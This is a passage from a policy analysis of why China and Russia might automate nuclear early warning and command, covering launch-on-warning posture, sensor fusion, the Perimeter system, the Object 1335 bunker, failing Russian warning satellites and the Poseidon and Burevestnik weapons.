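| Missile test | A long-range launch into the Pacific in 2024, the first outside China in 44 years | Whether it simulated a counterstrike, as one American analyst suggests |

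The Pentagon's newest report on the Chinese military, from December 2025, cautiously credits China with "progress on its attempts to achieve" an early warning counterstrike capability, according to the Arms Control Association. A Chinese white paper published a month earlier lists strategic early warning and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving, but does not announce a new posture.

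In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a July 2025 study for the Pentagon, Logan and Saunders (2025) conclude that China has what it needs for a rudimentary launch-on-warning posture (sensors that can track an attack, missiles that can launch at short notice, and a command system fast enough to connect them), but that the PLA did not appear to have adopted it yet. In February 2026, Saunders told The Economist that China was putting its forces on higher alert and becoming more capable of launch on warning, according to INSS's *America risks a nuclear-arms race with China* (2026).

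Few of China's missiles appear to be loaded, which limits how far the change can have gone. Kristensen and colleagues put the arsenal at about 600 warheads in July 2026, and other estimates by the same team put it at 620. Kristensen (2026) estimates that about 34 of these are on missiles, but this figure is uncertain and rests partly on US intelligence reports of heightened readiness during exercises. Even if all 34 were in the new silos, with one warhead per missile, only about one silo in ten could take part in a counterstrike without further preparation, though China could load more missiles in a crisis.

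Kristensen told The Cipher Brief that China's nuclear command system is not as sophisticated as that of the United States (*What Is the Actual State of China's Nuclear Force?*). China has had some foreign help with its early warning system, which President Putin named in 2019 as an area for Russian support (Baev 2026).

Chinese officials and officers disagree about whether the new posture is compatible with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The 2013 textbook claims that it is, because the enemy would already have launched. Fu Cong, a former head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said that launch on warning would break the promise, and called on all nuclear countries to abandon launch on warning. The disagreement makes it awkward for Beijing to acknowledge the posture, and unless Beijing acknowledges it, it can hardly explain how it would prevent a mistaken launch.

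### Why the new posture needs faster machines

A leader who retaliates only after an attack has landed needs to know who launched it and which of his forces are left. He can take hours or days to find out, while soldiers fetch warheads and mount them on missiles. Under early warning counterstrike, he needs to know what is in the air, where it came from and whether it is real, and a wrong answer could start a nuclear war. Kristensen, whom Cheng cites, expects China's version to leave only a couple of minutes to deliberate.

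China's chain of command may already be short. Saalman summarises a 2024 study for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which found that orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely go directly from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional operations. If so, automation could save little time in passing on orders, and more in interpreting sensor data.

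Chinese experts make much the same case for AI in nuclear forces as American experts do. *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons*, published in China Brief by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, reports that Chinese experts worry about commanders having more data than they can handle during an attack. They hope that AI could screen the data and sort real warnings from false ones, giving leaders more time. Some also expect it to suggest responses. The article concludes that China's move towards launch on warning gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI to process data.

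Others in China are doubtful. One observer points out that engineers lack good data for training such a system because there are few real examples. An enemy who knew how the system weighed information could mislead it by showing it some things and hiding others. Analysts have also warned about deepfakes, such as a fabricated recording of a foreign leader that reaches Chinese intelligence during a crisis.

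China could get the speed it needs without machine learning, as the United States did for decades by using rule-based software for launch on warning. But China is adding most of its sensors when machine learning is cheap and familiar, and it has less old equipment to work around, so its engineers can include machine learning from the start. Saalman lists radars and early warning platforms among the Chinese systems thought to use AI, along with the guidance of hypersonic gliders and of the DF-26, a truck-mounted missile that can reach Guam. She relies largely on technical journals, news reports and company statements, so her list shows where AI is probably in use but not how much officers depend on it.

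### What Chinese researchers fear from American AI

In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University published a study of AI and international security, which Saalman summarises. They argued that AI can do harm by weakening the belief that a country could retaliate, even if it does not make a disarming strike possible. They wrote that AI-assisted reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian worries that the United States would become able to track mobile missile launchers continuously.

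Chen and Zhu expected leaders in that position to feel pressure to strike first or to build more dangerous weapons to restore the balance. An arms race could then push countries to deploy AI systems before they were safe, and a government might eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

They did not think this was inevitable. A country could harden its silos, attack the enemy's sensors or deceive them, for example with false data designed to fool image-recognition software. Better reconnaissance might also calm a crisis by giving suspicious governments more reliable information about each other. The study therefore contains arguments for automating Chinese reconnaissance as well as fears about American automation.

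Later Chinese writing extends the worry to conventional weapons and hacking. According to China Brief, a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily* warned that swarms of drones could get through air defences and attack missiles, command posts and warning sensors. Sceptics reply that drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos and lack the range to hunt launchers hidden in remote mountains. Analysts at the National University of Defense Technology warn that an AI-assisted cyberattack might paralyse nuclear systems quickly, and that a country relying on launch on warning would have very little time to work out who was responsible.

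The broadest recent account of these fears is a review of more than 100 Chinese civilian and military studies by Chris Buckley of The New York Times, published on 23 November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers warn AI could help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China fears an attack as soon as any weapon leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese summary of the review by 聯合新聞網. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said that China had to consider whether the United States might combine AI reconnaissance, precision weapons and missile defence to weaken Chinese retaliation.

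Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science, cited in the review, wrote that the United States could use AI and other technologies to shorten its nuclear decisions from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". No published American plan contains this scenario. American commanders have said they want AI to speed up human decisions, but have not said by how much.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with how American warning works. The range of 15 to 30 minutes matches the flight times of submarine missiles and ICBMs, so it seems to cover the whole attack rather than the roughly seven minutes the president has to decide in Blair's timeline. A president who decided in 90 seconds would also be acting on satellite data alone, because faster software would not help ground radars detect ICBMs any sooner.

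A 90-second decision is easier to imagine if the United States attacked first. US officers might see a launcher leave its shelter, and software might propose a weapon to strike it with almost at once. That is close to the fear Brown describes. But even a missile from a nearby submarine might take about 15 minutes to arrive, and the launcher could move in that time.

These writings may not reflect the Chinese government's views. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review describes fears and forecasts, contains no official Chinese statement and does not show that AI can already find the missiles. Saalman notes that Chinese academic work on the subject draws heavily on Western writing. Some of the alarm may therefore come from American claims about what AI will do. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that nuclear experts have much influence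 on Xi's decisions. Still, military researchers keep returning to the same fear, and the silos and warning satellites are consistent with the government sharing it.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

China's armed forces would be buying AI even if they had no nuclear weapons. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* explains that Chinese doctrine divides military modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation supplies vehicles and weapons, informatisation connects them through computers and networks, and "intelligentization" adds AI. Xi called for faster progress on intelligentization at the 2017 Party congress. Yuan (2026) describes 2035 as an important milestone for the PLA.

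The PLA's interest in AI has turned into demand for particular products. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024, covering AI for uses including command, communications, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. What a unit requested may differ from what it received or used, but thousands of requests are good evidence that the interest goes beyond speeches.

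None of this is specific to nuclear weapons, but the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, has both conventional and nuclear missions and sometimes uses the same equipment for both. Crews can quickly swap a DF-26 missile's conventional warhead for a nuclear one. The Stockholm institute SIPRI counted about 216 DF-26 launchers in 2024 and classed half of them as having a nuclear role, according to Cheng. Targeting software bought to help these units hit ships or airfields would go to officers who also prepare for nuclear war. The order to use nuclear weapons would still have to come from the Central Military Commission, so shared software is more likely to affect planning and targeting than the authority to launch.

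The Rocket Force is also studying how AI could help ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past defences, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, a French account of the New York Times review. Such software would work after launch, so the leader would still decide whether to launch. It could make retaliation more reliable, which might give the leader less reason to rush that decision.

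China's military AI programme has strong political support. In July 2026 Xi gathered senior officials to discuss military uses of AI. But the programme is limited by its access to chips, the best of which are American. A report to the US Congress in November 2026 claimed that the PLA was trying to obtain advanced Nvidia chips. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security told The New York Times that America's lead in chips worries Beijing. This suggests that China feels pressure to automate partly because it expects to be behind.

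Some of the warnings about AI come from inside the PLA. Clubic reports that two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of how AI could amplify false information and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command. Officers who are enthusiastic about AI in general may not trust it with nuclear warnings.

### Party control and the Rocket Force

The Party has always insisted on controlling the army, and Xi has tightened that control. He has repeatedly removed leaders of the Rocket Force. Cheng thinks the purges suggest that Xi lacks confidence in the force's readiness and wants more political control over it. She expects him to be reluctant to authorize officers in advance to fire nuclear weapons.

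Xi's reluctance to delegate launch authority could encourage automation. During the Cold War, some American commanders could use nuclear weapons without waiting for the president's order. If Xi rules this out, a warning has to reach him and his order has to reach the missiles before an attack kills him or destroys them. That requires quick assessment and communications that keep working under attack. Machines that monitor launchers and report directly to Beijing might also appeal to a leader who does not trust his officers' reports.

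The Party also seems to be bringing the warning system under more direct control of its top leaders. The Strategic Support Force, a separate branch of the PLA, ran the large radars until Xi dissolved it in 2024. Cheng thinks the change probably gives the Central Military Commission more oversight of early warning.

Distrust could also slow automation down. A leader who suspects that officers have misled him about their missiles has reason to doubt the software they bought and tested. If he cannot check how a program produced its result, he has to trust the engineers who built it. Storing warheads apart from missiles is a simple form of political control, because a disloyal or panicking crew has no warhead to fire. Early warning counterstrike gives up some of that protection for speed. Decker Eveleth, an American analyst, suggests that the 2024 missile test may have been meant partly to show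 China's leaders that the force was reliable, which would make sense if they doubted it.

The Rocket Force may sometimes value speed over caution. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, report that the head of an office at its equipment research academy was praised for eliminating security measures that had slowed command and control. They cite the case as a sign that quicker reactions may mean less protection against false alarms or unauthorised use. However, this is a single case, they do not say who gave the praise, and the measures may have been redundant paperwork.

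The Party has reason to want machines that carry information to Xi and orders from him, but to oppose any that could launch weapons on their own. A system like Perimeter would let China retaliate without him, but the Party would no longer control the country's most important decision.

### Would China wait for two sensors?

Richter and Tom, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, searched Chinese military and technical publications for signs of how China would guard against a mistaken launch. They think China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system. In 2021 a writer in the *PLA Daily* cited false alarms from 1980 and 1983 to argue against building one, and Xi has since agreed with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, wrote in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more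 likely, apparently an indirect criticism of China's own posture. Public statements cannot rule out a secret system, but these fit what the Party would want anyway.

Richter and Tom are more worried about whether China follows dual phenomenology, the American rule that two kinds of sensor should both report an attack. China has infrared satellites and radars, so it could adopt the rule. They think it probably has not, partly because Chinese engineers put so much effort into fusing data from different sensors.

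If satellites and radars report separately, officers can notice when they disagree. A fusion program combines measurements from both, such as heat, speed and the strength of the radar echo, into a single estimate of the probability of an attack. This can be faster and more accurate than using either sensor alone, and it still works if one fails. But an officer who sees only a high probability may not know whether both sensors detected missiles or whether a strong signal from one outweighed the lack of a signal from the other. With only minutes to decide, he might act on the estimate without asking.

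The studies that Richter and Tom found mostly treat false alarms as an engineering problem. Researchers connected with a missile test site at Korla in Xinjiang wanted to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. A team that included researchers from the Air Force Early Warning Academy reviewed why infrared satellites report missiles that are not there and how software might suppress such reports. Some Chinese analysts think AI can tell real alarms from false ones without slowing a counterstrike.

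In 2018, an earlier review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that they focused mainly on avoiding false negatives, where a system misses a real attack, while American military analysts had different priorities. The Chinese focus is understandable in a country that fears losing a small arsenal to a surprise attack. But tuning a detector to miss fewer attacks usually causes more false alarms, unless its designers also improve the sensors or the software.

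This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because it comes from engineering papers and China would keep its rules for launching nuclear weapons secret. NORAD's Pathfinder software also fuses data from many sensors, yet the United States still looks for confirmation from satellites and radar. Richter and Tom accept that fusion does not prove China lacks a two-sensor rule, and that nobody can be highly confident either way. They would think the rule more likely if Chinese writers treated fused data as advice only, described separate algorithms for each type of sensor, or reported more discussion of false alarms among China's leaders. They found few such signs.

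Slower weapons, such as cruise missiles and stealth bombers, give off too little heat for satellites to detect easily. Richter and Tom think China wants to detect these weapons mainly to shoot them down, and does not intend such a warning to trigger a nuclear launch. If they are right, fewer kinds of false alarm could lead to a counterstrike. But one Chinese expert argued in the *Global Times* in 2022 that a country cannot tell whether an approaching Tomahawk cruise missile is nuclear, and might be forced to consider using its own nuclear weapons first.

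### Is the build-up defensive?

How far China will go in automating its arsenal depends partly on what the arsenal is for. Hui Zhang argues that Chinese leaders have always designed it around whichever country they saw as the main enemy. The force of the 1980s was meant to counter the Soviet Union and had almost no capacity to retaliate against the United States, then almost an ally. After 2011 Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary, and during Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 it decided how large its new force would be. According to Zhang, the leaders worried most that American counterforce weapons and missile defences would leave them unable to strike back.

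Marshall Billingslea, a former US envoy for arms control, told a Senate committee in December 2025 that China was seeking at least nuclear parity with the United States and, he believed, intended to overtake it (Lokmat Times, *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks*, 2025). He expected China to have as many operational strategic weapons as the United States by 2035, if not sooner. He also warned that launch on warning creates "a hair trigger kind of environment", and that AI could cause real problems if people did not fully control it.

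The numbers make his forecast look ambitious. The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. To match that in 2035, China would have to add about 1,150 to its present 620 and deploy them all:

(1,770 − 620) ÷ 9 years = about 128 warheads a year

China's arsenal has grown by an average of 47 warheads a year on Zhang's figures (290 in 2019 to 620 in 2026) and 100 a year on the Pentagon's (200 in 2020 to 600 in 2024). Even at the faster rate, China would have about 1,520 warheads in 2035 and would have to take most of them out of storage. It could speed up production, but its recent pace would not bring parity by then.

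Several specialists take positions in between. Cheng thinks parity is probably not a goal in itself. Zhao sees both insecurity and ambition in Chinese policy, and blames the secrecy and loyalty around Xi for reducing debate about it. Brown has argued that China wants to deter other countries from intervening in a conventional war over Taiwan. Brown's view makes defence and ambition hard to separate, because missiles that can survive an American attack would protect China from nuclear threats and could also make it bolder towards its neighbours.

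Zhang expects the extent of China's build-up to depend heavily on what the United States builds. If he is right, the pressure to automate early warning should ease if Washington limits its missile defences and counterforce weapons. Such limits would help less if China is also preparing for limited nuclear war around Taiwan. Chinese commanders would then want software that could compare targets, choose among low-yield warheads and follow a fast-moving battle. Cheng does see growing Chinese interest in such warheads. Warning satellites and fast communications would be useful in either case, so they are weak evidence for either reading. Software for planning limited nuclear strikes would be much stronger evidence that China is preparing for limited nuclear war.

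## What is pushing Russia to automate?

Soviet planners feared decapitation, a strike that would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. They built Perimeter, which Western writers often call Dead Hand, so that an order could still reach the missiles. Russia has kept the system and recently enlarged a bunker linked to it. Russia's warning satellites have been failing, and Ukrainian drones have hit its radars and bombers. Worry about American missile defence has also led Russia to develop nuclear weapons that travel for hours or days without a crew.

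### Fear of decapitation

In the 1980s the US Navy acquired submarine missiles accurate enough to destroy silos and command bunkers. Earlier ones had been useful mainly against cities. Submarines could also fire from much closer to Moscow than the ICBM silos in the United States, which would leave Soviet leaders less time to respond.

Satellites could do little about this. According to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2015), a blog by the Geneva-based specialist Pavel Podvig, the old Soviet warning satellites could not detect launches from submarines, and even satellites that detected them would have given leaders little extra time. The Soviet Union could therefore never rely fully on dual phenomenology, the American practice of checking satellite reports against radar.

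Podvig (2026) writes in *Is the Dead Hand back?* that riding out an attack before retaliating was the main Soviet plan from the early 1970s and that Russia, by all indications, uses the same approach today. When sensors report an attack, the leaders can issue a "preliminary command", an enabling order that comes before any order to launch. Reserve command posts and backup communication channels would carry the launch order. Sensors that detect nuclear explosions on Russian soil provide a second check on the warning.

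A nuclear explosion is much harder to mistake for something else than a bright spot detected by a satellite. But a government that waits for an explosion before retaliating loses whatever the first warheads hit, which could include its own leaders. Russia's 2024 doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" about a missile launch, so its leaders could also fire before any warheads land if they trusted their sensors.

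The rule that a second official must sign the president's order guards against a rash president, but it also makes the normal procedure easier to block. An attacker could do so by killing either Putin or both of the officials who can cosign. Unless successors had taken over their powers, Russia would then need some other way to authorise retaliation.

### How Perimeter works

The best-known description comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces who helped develop the system. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats the sequence of checks he gave to *Wired* magazine. The table also includes what David Hoffman, who wrote the book *The Dead Hand*, has said about the bunker crew.

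| Step | Who or what does it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Senior leader | Switches the system on in a crisis |
| Search for explosions | Machine | Looks for a nuclear explosion in readings of ground shock, radiation and air pressure |
| Check on the leadership | Machine | Tests the links to the General Staff, and shuts down if they work and 15 minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of attack |
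| Transfer of authority | Machine | Gives launch authority to the crew of a protected bunker if the links are dead |
| Decision | Three duty officers | Decide whether to launch the command rockets |
| Transmission | Command rockets | Broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles |

The command rockets carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They can still transmit after an attack has wrecked cables and ground stations, and their height gives the signal a long range. The first ones were modified SS-17 ICBMs, according to Warrior Maven, an American defence website. Their successor, the Sirena-M, is based on the newer Yars ICBM, and Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported a test and the first deployment at Yurya in 2022.

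Yarynich defended Perimeter as a restraint on Soviet leaders. A leader who received a warning he did not trust could switch the system on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if he died. If the warning was false, nothing would explode and the system would shut down. Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, which makes more sense if it was meant to steady Soviet leaders than to frighten American ones. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* recounts that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey hoped "to God the Soviets were more sensible than that".

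The argument works for false alarms in peacetime, when no warheads are exploding, but it is weaker once a war has begun. Suppose an enemy cut Russian military communications with conventional missiles and cyberattacks, and then a single nuclear weapon exploded on Russian territory. Both of the machine's conditions would be met even though Russia's leaders might be alive and trying to end the war, and the outcome would depend on the bunker crew.

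### Can it launch without people?

In 1993 Bruce Blair described the system to The New York Times as more automatic. He said that if sensors detected an attack on Moscow and the links to top commanders broke, the system itself would send low-frequency signals to the command rockets, and many of Russia's missiles could then launch without their crews. By 2007 he was calling the system "semi-automatic".

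Hoffman says Soviet officials considered a fully automatic machine but thought it crazy, and left the decision to the three officers. Podvig has denied for 20 years that the Soviet Union ever built such a machine. Sovietologist's *No, the Soviets Did NOT Build a "Doomsday Machine"* (2009), a blog post written after Wired used the phrase "Doomsday Machine", quotes Podvig to make the same point.

Former Soviet officials interviewed by an American defence contractor in the early 1990s contradicted each other about whether Moscow had an automatic launch system. Varfolomey Korobushin, a retired general of the Rocket Forces, said that Russia had a system that would launch all its missiles automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis. Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, said that designers had produced such a system but that the head of the General Staff had rejected it on Korobushin's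 advice. No published document settles which account is correct.

Most of the evidence now suggests that a human crew decides whether to launch. Yarynich, who worked on the system, held this view. Hoffman and Podvig reached the same conclusion, and Blair moved towards it. But the four probably relied on some of the same former officers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent accounts would be.

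If the crew does make the decision, it may also have little information to go on. Three officers sealed underground would know that a machine had reported explosions and that the General Staff was not answering. They could listen for other signs of life on the radio, but they might be unable to check who had attacked or whether the attack was over. Perimeter keeps a human in the loop, but that person's choice depends on two facts that a machine has already established.

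### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In September 2026 the Danish outlet Danwatch, The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, an investigative group founded by an exiled opponent of the Kremlin, published an investigation of a bunker inside a mountain in the Urals that the Russian military calls Object 1335. According to Digi24's Romanian account, *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei*, Danwatch analysed more than two million documents and found thousands of orders for the site between 2018 and 2024. The orders included enough steel for three Eiffel Towers, enough cement for a tower of 30 to 40 storeys, and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable.

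Many news organisations reported that Russia had reactivated Dead Hand. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) includes both this claim and Podvig's objection that Russia had never switched the system off. He accepts that Russia has carried out a significant upgrade but sees no sign of a change in how nuclear command works. He also disagrees that the work shows paranoia, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack.

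Earlier statements support his point about continuity. The commander of the Rocket Forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of the forces' main staff, later said it was working and had "even been improved". The Moscow Times (2020) reported that Putin told officials at a November 2020 meeting to keep upgrading nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today".

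Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist, thinks Russia's construction reflects worry about growing American capabilities, according to *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"* (Есина, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta. A lecturer at Norway's military academy links the work to American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. That can hardly explain the purchases Danwatch documented, which ended in 2024, because the United States first dropped those bombs on Iran in June 2025. A general fear of more accurate weapons fits the dates better.

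Steel, cement, ventilation equipment and protective suits would help a crew survive whether or not its computers had changed, so the purchases are better evidence of work on the bunker than of changes to the machines inside it. Danwatch's sources, who include senior Russian military figures, describe a modern, highly automated version of Perimeter. That could mean it has new software, or only that the sequence Yarynich described now runs on newer equipment.

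### Satellites, radars and bombers

Russia's current warning satellites, the Tundra series, replaced a Soviet system called Oko. Each Oko satellite could watch for American launches about six hours a day, so Russia needed four for continuous coverage and more than twice as many for reliable detection. The last two failed in late 2014, and Russia had no working warning satellites until it launched the first Tundra in November 2015.

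Russia has launched six Tundra missile-warning satellites and needs at least four for a working constellation, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). Headlines in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* list four in operation in January 2024 and three in March 2025. In December 2025, Podvig reported that only one still appeared to be working.

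He inferred this from the satellites' orbits, which operators have to correct for drift at fairly regular intervals. Outsiders can observe these corrections. Nasha Niva, a Belarusian outlet, reports that one satellite last made a correction in March 2025 and another in July. The third, Cosmos-2552, was due to make one in November, but observers had not seen it do so. A satellite that misses a correction may still be able to detect missiles, and a few days later Podvig published a follow-up headlined "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet". The number in use therefore remains uncertain.

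That leaves Russia more dependent on its ground radars, which are vulnerable to drones. Ukrainian drones attacked a radar site at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and apparently damaged both of its radars. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) could not establish whether they had resumed work by August 2026, or whether an attack reported at Orsk three days after the Armavir attack did any damage. Charter 97's *Giant Hole In Radar Coverage In Russia* cites a military journalist who claimed that Ukraine had disabled three strategic radars, which goes well beyond what Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces could confirm. More convincingly, the journalist explained that the radars were easy targets because they look for missiles high above the horizon and cannot track small drones flying low.

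These attacks were dangerous because Russia treats its warning system as part of its nuclear forces. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal, explains that Russian doctrine already allowed nuclear first use after an attack on key parts of the warning or command system. The 2024 doctrine also allows nuclear use after attacks on critical facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and had its own reasons to hit the radars, but a Russian officer could have read the damage as preparation for an American strike.

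On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. Using satellite images, Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95 bombers destroyed, and they note a report of one more damaged. They estimate that Russia has about 60 long-range bombers, so the confirmed loss is about a tenth of the fleet. Russia then moved most of its Tu-95s to a base in the Far East and scattered its newer Tu-160s.

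Russia did not respond to either set of attacks with nuclear weapons. A machine applying the doctrine as a fixed rule might have treated the damage at Armavir as a reason to prepare for retaliation, but Russia's leaders could consider who had attacked and what else was happening.

The attacks do create a clear case for automating the defence of nuclear bases. Russia is already equipping its silo complexes with Dym-2, a new defensive system that has automated grenade launchers and remote-controlled machine guns. The system operates close to nuclear weapons but has no part in launching them. A mistake could kill a soldier or a passer-by, which is serious but far less dangerous than a mistaken launch.

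### What poor warning argues for

A government with unreliable warning may learn of an attack only when warheads explode, some perhaps on its command posts. It can then retaliate only by means it has arranged in advance. Perimeter's explosion sensors and command rockets would work even if Russia had no warning satellites, so each satellite Russia loses makes the system more valuable. Podvig reasoned this way after Oko failed, calling satellites useful to Russia but not crucial.

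Poor equipment is also a reason not to trust machines. A program that assesses attacks has no data where radar coverage is missing, and engineers who fill the gap with assumptions may hide it from the officers who rely on the result. Perimeter's test of whether the leadership has survived has a similar weakness, because a lost connection may mean that commanders are dead or that a cable is broken. A lost connection would be stronger evidence of their deaths if Russia maintained its communications better.

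Russian communications have not always been in good condition. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, an account from the years after the Soviet collapse, describes reports that the central command system sometimes slipped into a neutral mode in which it could not send orders. A few times, individual silos or regiments signaled that they had gone into "combat mode". The main system could still prevent an accidental launch, and Russian officials denied that it was deteriorating. The reports do not describe today's equipment, but an automatic system would have had to interpret those same false signals.

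Podvig once argued that faulty warning satellites were worse for Russia than none, partly because of the Soviet false alarm of 1983. The host of an Arms Control Wonk podcast (2015) summarised this view and added that he was terrified of what Russia might do without working satellites. If Russian leaders intend to ride out an attack, losing the satellites does them little harm and removes a source of false reports. But if they would consider launching on warning in a crisis, they might treat a loss of satellite data as the start of an attack.

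Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, also found that cutting the number of warheads on alert to about 500 on each side would not reduce the danger of a launch caused by a false alarm or misread data. The cut would hardly change how vulnerable Russia's forces were to a first strike, so the pressure to act on a warning would remain.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia is also automating delivery. It presents both weapons below as answers to American missile defence, which its leaders have long believed could one day stop Russian retaliation. Golden Dome gives them another reason to believe this. The details come from Kristensen and colleagues and from Podvig's blog.

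| | Poseidon | Burevestnik |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Nuclear-powered torpedo | Nuclear-powered cruise missile |
| Launch platform | Special submarines, with up to six each | Launchers on land |
| Latest known test | October 2025 | October 2025, over a long range |
| Record | One test apparently aborted in 2022 | Nearly a dozen failures |
| Status in March 2026 | Probably not operational, with delivery due in 2027 | Suspected base near Cherepovets still unfinished |

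One Burevestnik missile failed and sank at sea, and an attempt to recover it killed five scientists and two soldiers. The suspected Burevestnik base has nine launch pads next to a warhead store, which Russia does not normally do. Russia has one submarine in service for its Poseidon torpedoes, launched a second in November 2025 and plans at least one more. Three submarines could carry 18 torpedoes.

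Both weapons have to do more on their own than a ballistic missile, mainly because they travel for so long. If Poseidon covered 10,000 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour, it would take just over four days. A cruise missile flying the same distance at 900 kilometres an hour would take about 11 hours. These speeds are illustrative assumptions, but even much faster versions would travel for far longer than the half-hour an ICBM takes.

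During that time, Poseidon would have to maintain its depth, work out its position without satellite navigation, avoid the seabed and regulate its reactor. Burevestnik would have to do much the same in the air, following a planned route while flying low enough to avoid radar. Engineers can write fixed rules for all of this, and ordinary cruise missiles have followed programmed routes for decades. Neither weapon is known to use machine learning or to choose its own target.

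The danger is greater for Poseidon because radio signals travel poorly through water. If Russia agreed to a ceasefire a day after launching it, Moscow might be unable to stop it. A ballistic missile cannot be recalled either, but it arrives so soon that the war has almost no time to change. Burevestnik could in principle receive an abort order by radio, though its designers might leave out the receiver to prevent an enemy from sending a false order.

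Chris McGuire, formerly the State Department's lead expert on US–Russian nuclear weapons, told ChinaTalk that US officials have long worried about accidents and escalation involving Poseidon. He would be comfortable with a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems because he thinks their military value may be small.

That value looks small for Russia too, because it already deploys far more warheads than American defences could stop now or in the near future. The two weapons guard against a missile shield that may never be built. They also show that missile defence can encourage automation even when nobody wants faster decisions. Russia chose slow weapons that could go round or under a shield, and a torpedo that travels for four days has to operate without a crew.

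### Chips, staff and the war

Western countries have restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and many Russian programmers left the country that year. Both should slow Russian work on large AI models, which need thousands of advanced chips and people who know how to use them. Russia can still smuggle chips, buy Chinese ones or adapt models that foreign companies publish, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

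These shortages matter much less for Perimeter. Checking a few sensors and a communications link requires no modern AI, and the system entered service in 1985 with the electronics then available. A lack of advanced chips would do more to limit software that searches satellite images for American launchers or combines data from many sensors. Sanctions could therefore leave Russia with older automation in its command system while making it harder to acquire AI that might improve its early warning.

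The war also uses factories and money that Russia needs to modernise its nuclear forces. Russia has kept saying since 2023 that it has replaced about 90% of its Soviet-era ICBMs, which suggests that progress has stalled. Kristensen and colleagues think industry may be giving priority to the war. The new Sarmat ICBM was due in 2018. It flew successfully in April 2022, but a failed test in 2024 badly damaged its silo, and Russia did not announce the next known success until May 2026. The air force was due to receive four modernised Tu-160 bombers in 2025 but had received only two by early January 2026. Given these delays, Russia will probably also struggle to replace complex warning satellites.

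But the war gives Russia strong reasons to develop AI for conventional weapons, because jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can recognise its target does not need the link. Pranay Vaddi, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that both sides in Ukraine have rapidly developed military technology, including attack drones with some automation. He thinks countries prefer this kind of warfare because the consequences of using nuclear weapons are so terrible.

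Russia's progress with drones is poor evidence that it is automating nuclear command. A drone that picks out tanks relies on a camera and thousands of training images, and its users tolerate mistakes that no nuclear commander would accept. There is no public evidence that Russia uses machine learning to assess a nuclear attack or transmit a launch order. The known changes to its nuclear command system are a stronger bunker and newer command rockets.

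Automation is most likely to spread from Russia's conventional forces to its nuclear forces through weapons that serve both roles. Nearly all of Russia's shorter-range nuclear launchers can also fire conventional weapons, and Russia has used several types against Ukraine. Targeting software that worked well there could stay with the same units if they received nuclear warheads. Russia is thought to keep those warheads in central storage, so people would still have to decide to release and move them.

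### Does Russia have more reason than the United States to automate?

McGuire argued in 2026 that Russia has an automated system because its leaders "don't trust their people to use the weapon" and because its military is less professional than America's. He argued that the United States trains its crews to carry out a valid order and is confident that they will, so automating the chain of command would bring it little benefit and substantial risk. For Russia, he said, an automated system might be preferable after a decapitation strike.

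Distrust is a poor explanation for Perimeter as Yarynich and Hoffman describe it. The system gives three officers the power to start a nuclear retaliation with no superior to stop them, which requires a great deal of trust. Distrust would better explain a machine that needed no crew, or one whose command rockets could fire missiles directly so that ordinary launch crews could not refuse. Blair's 1993 account described the rockets as able to do this, and if he was right, McGuire's argument about distrust has some support.

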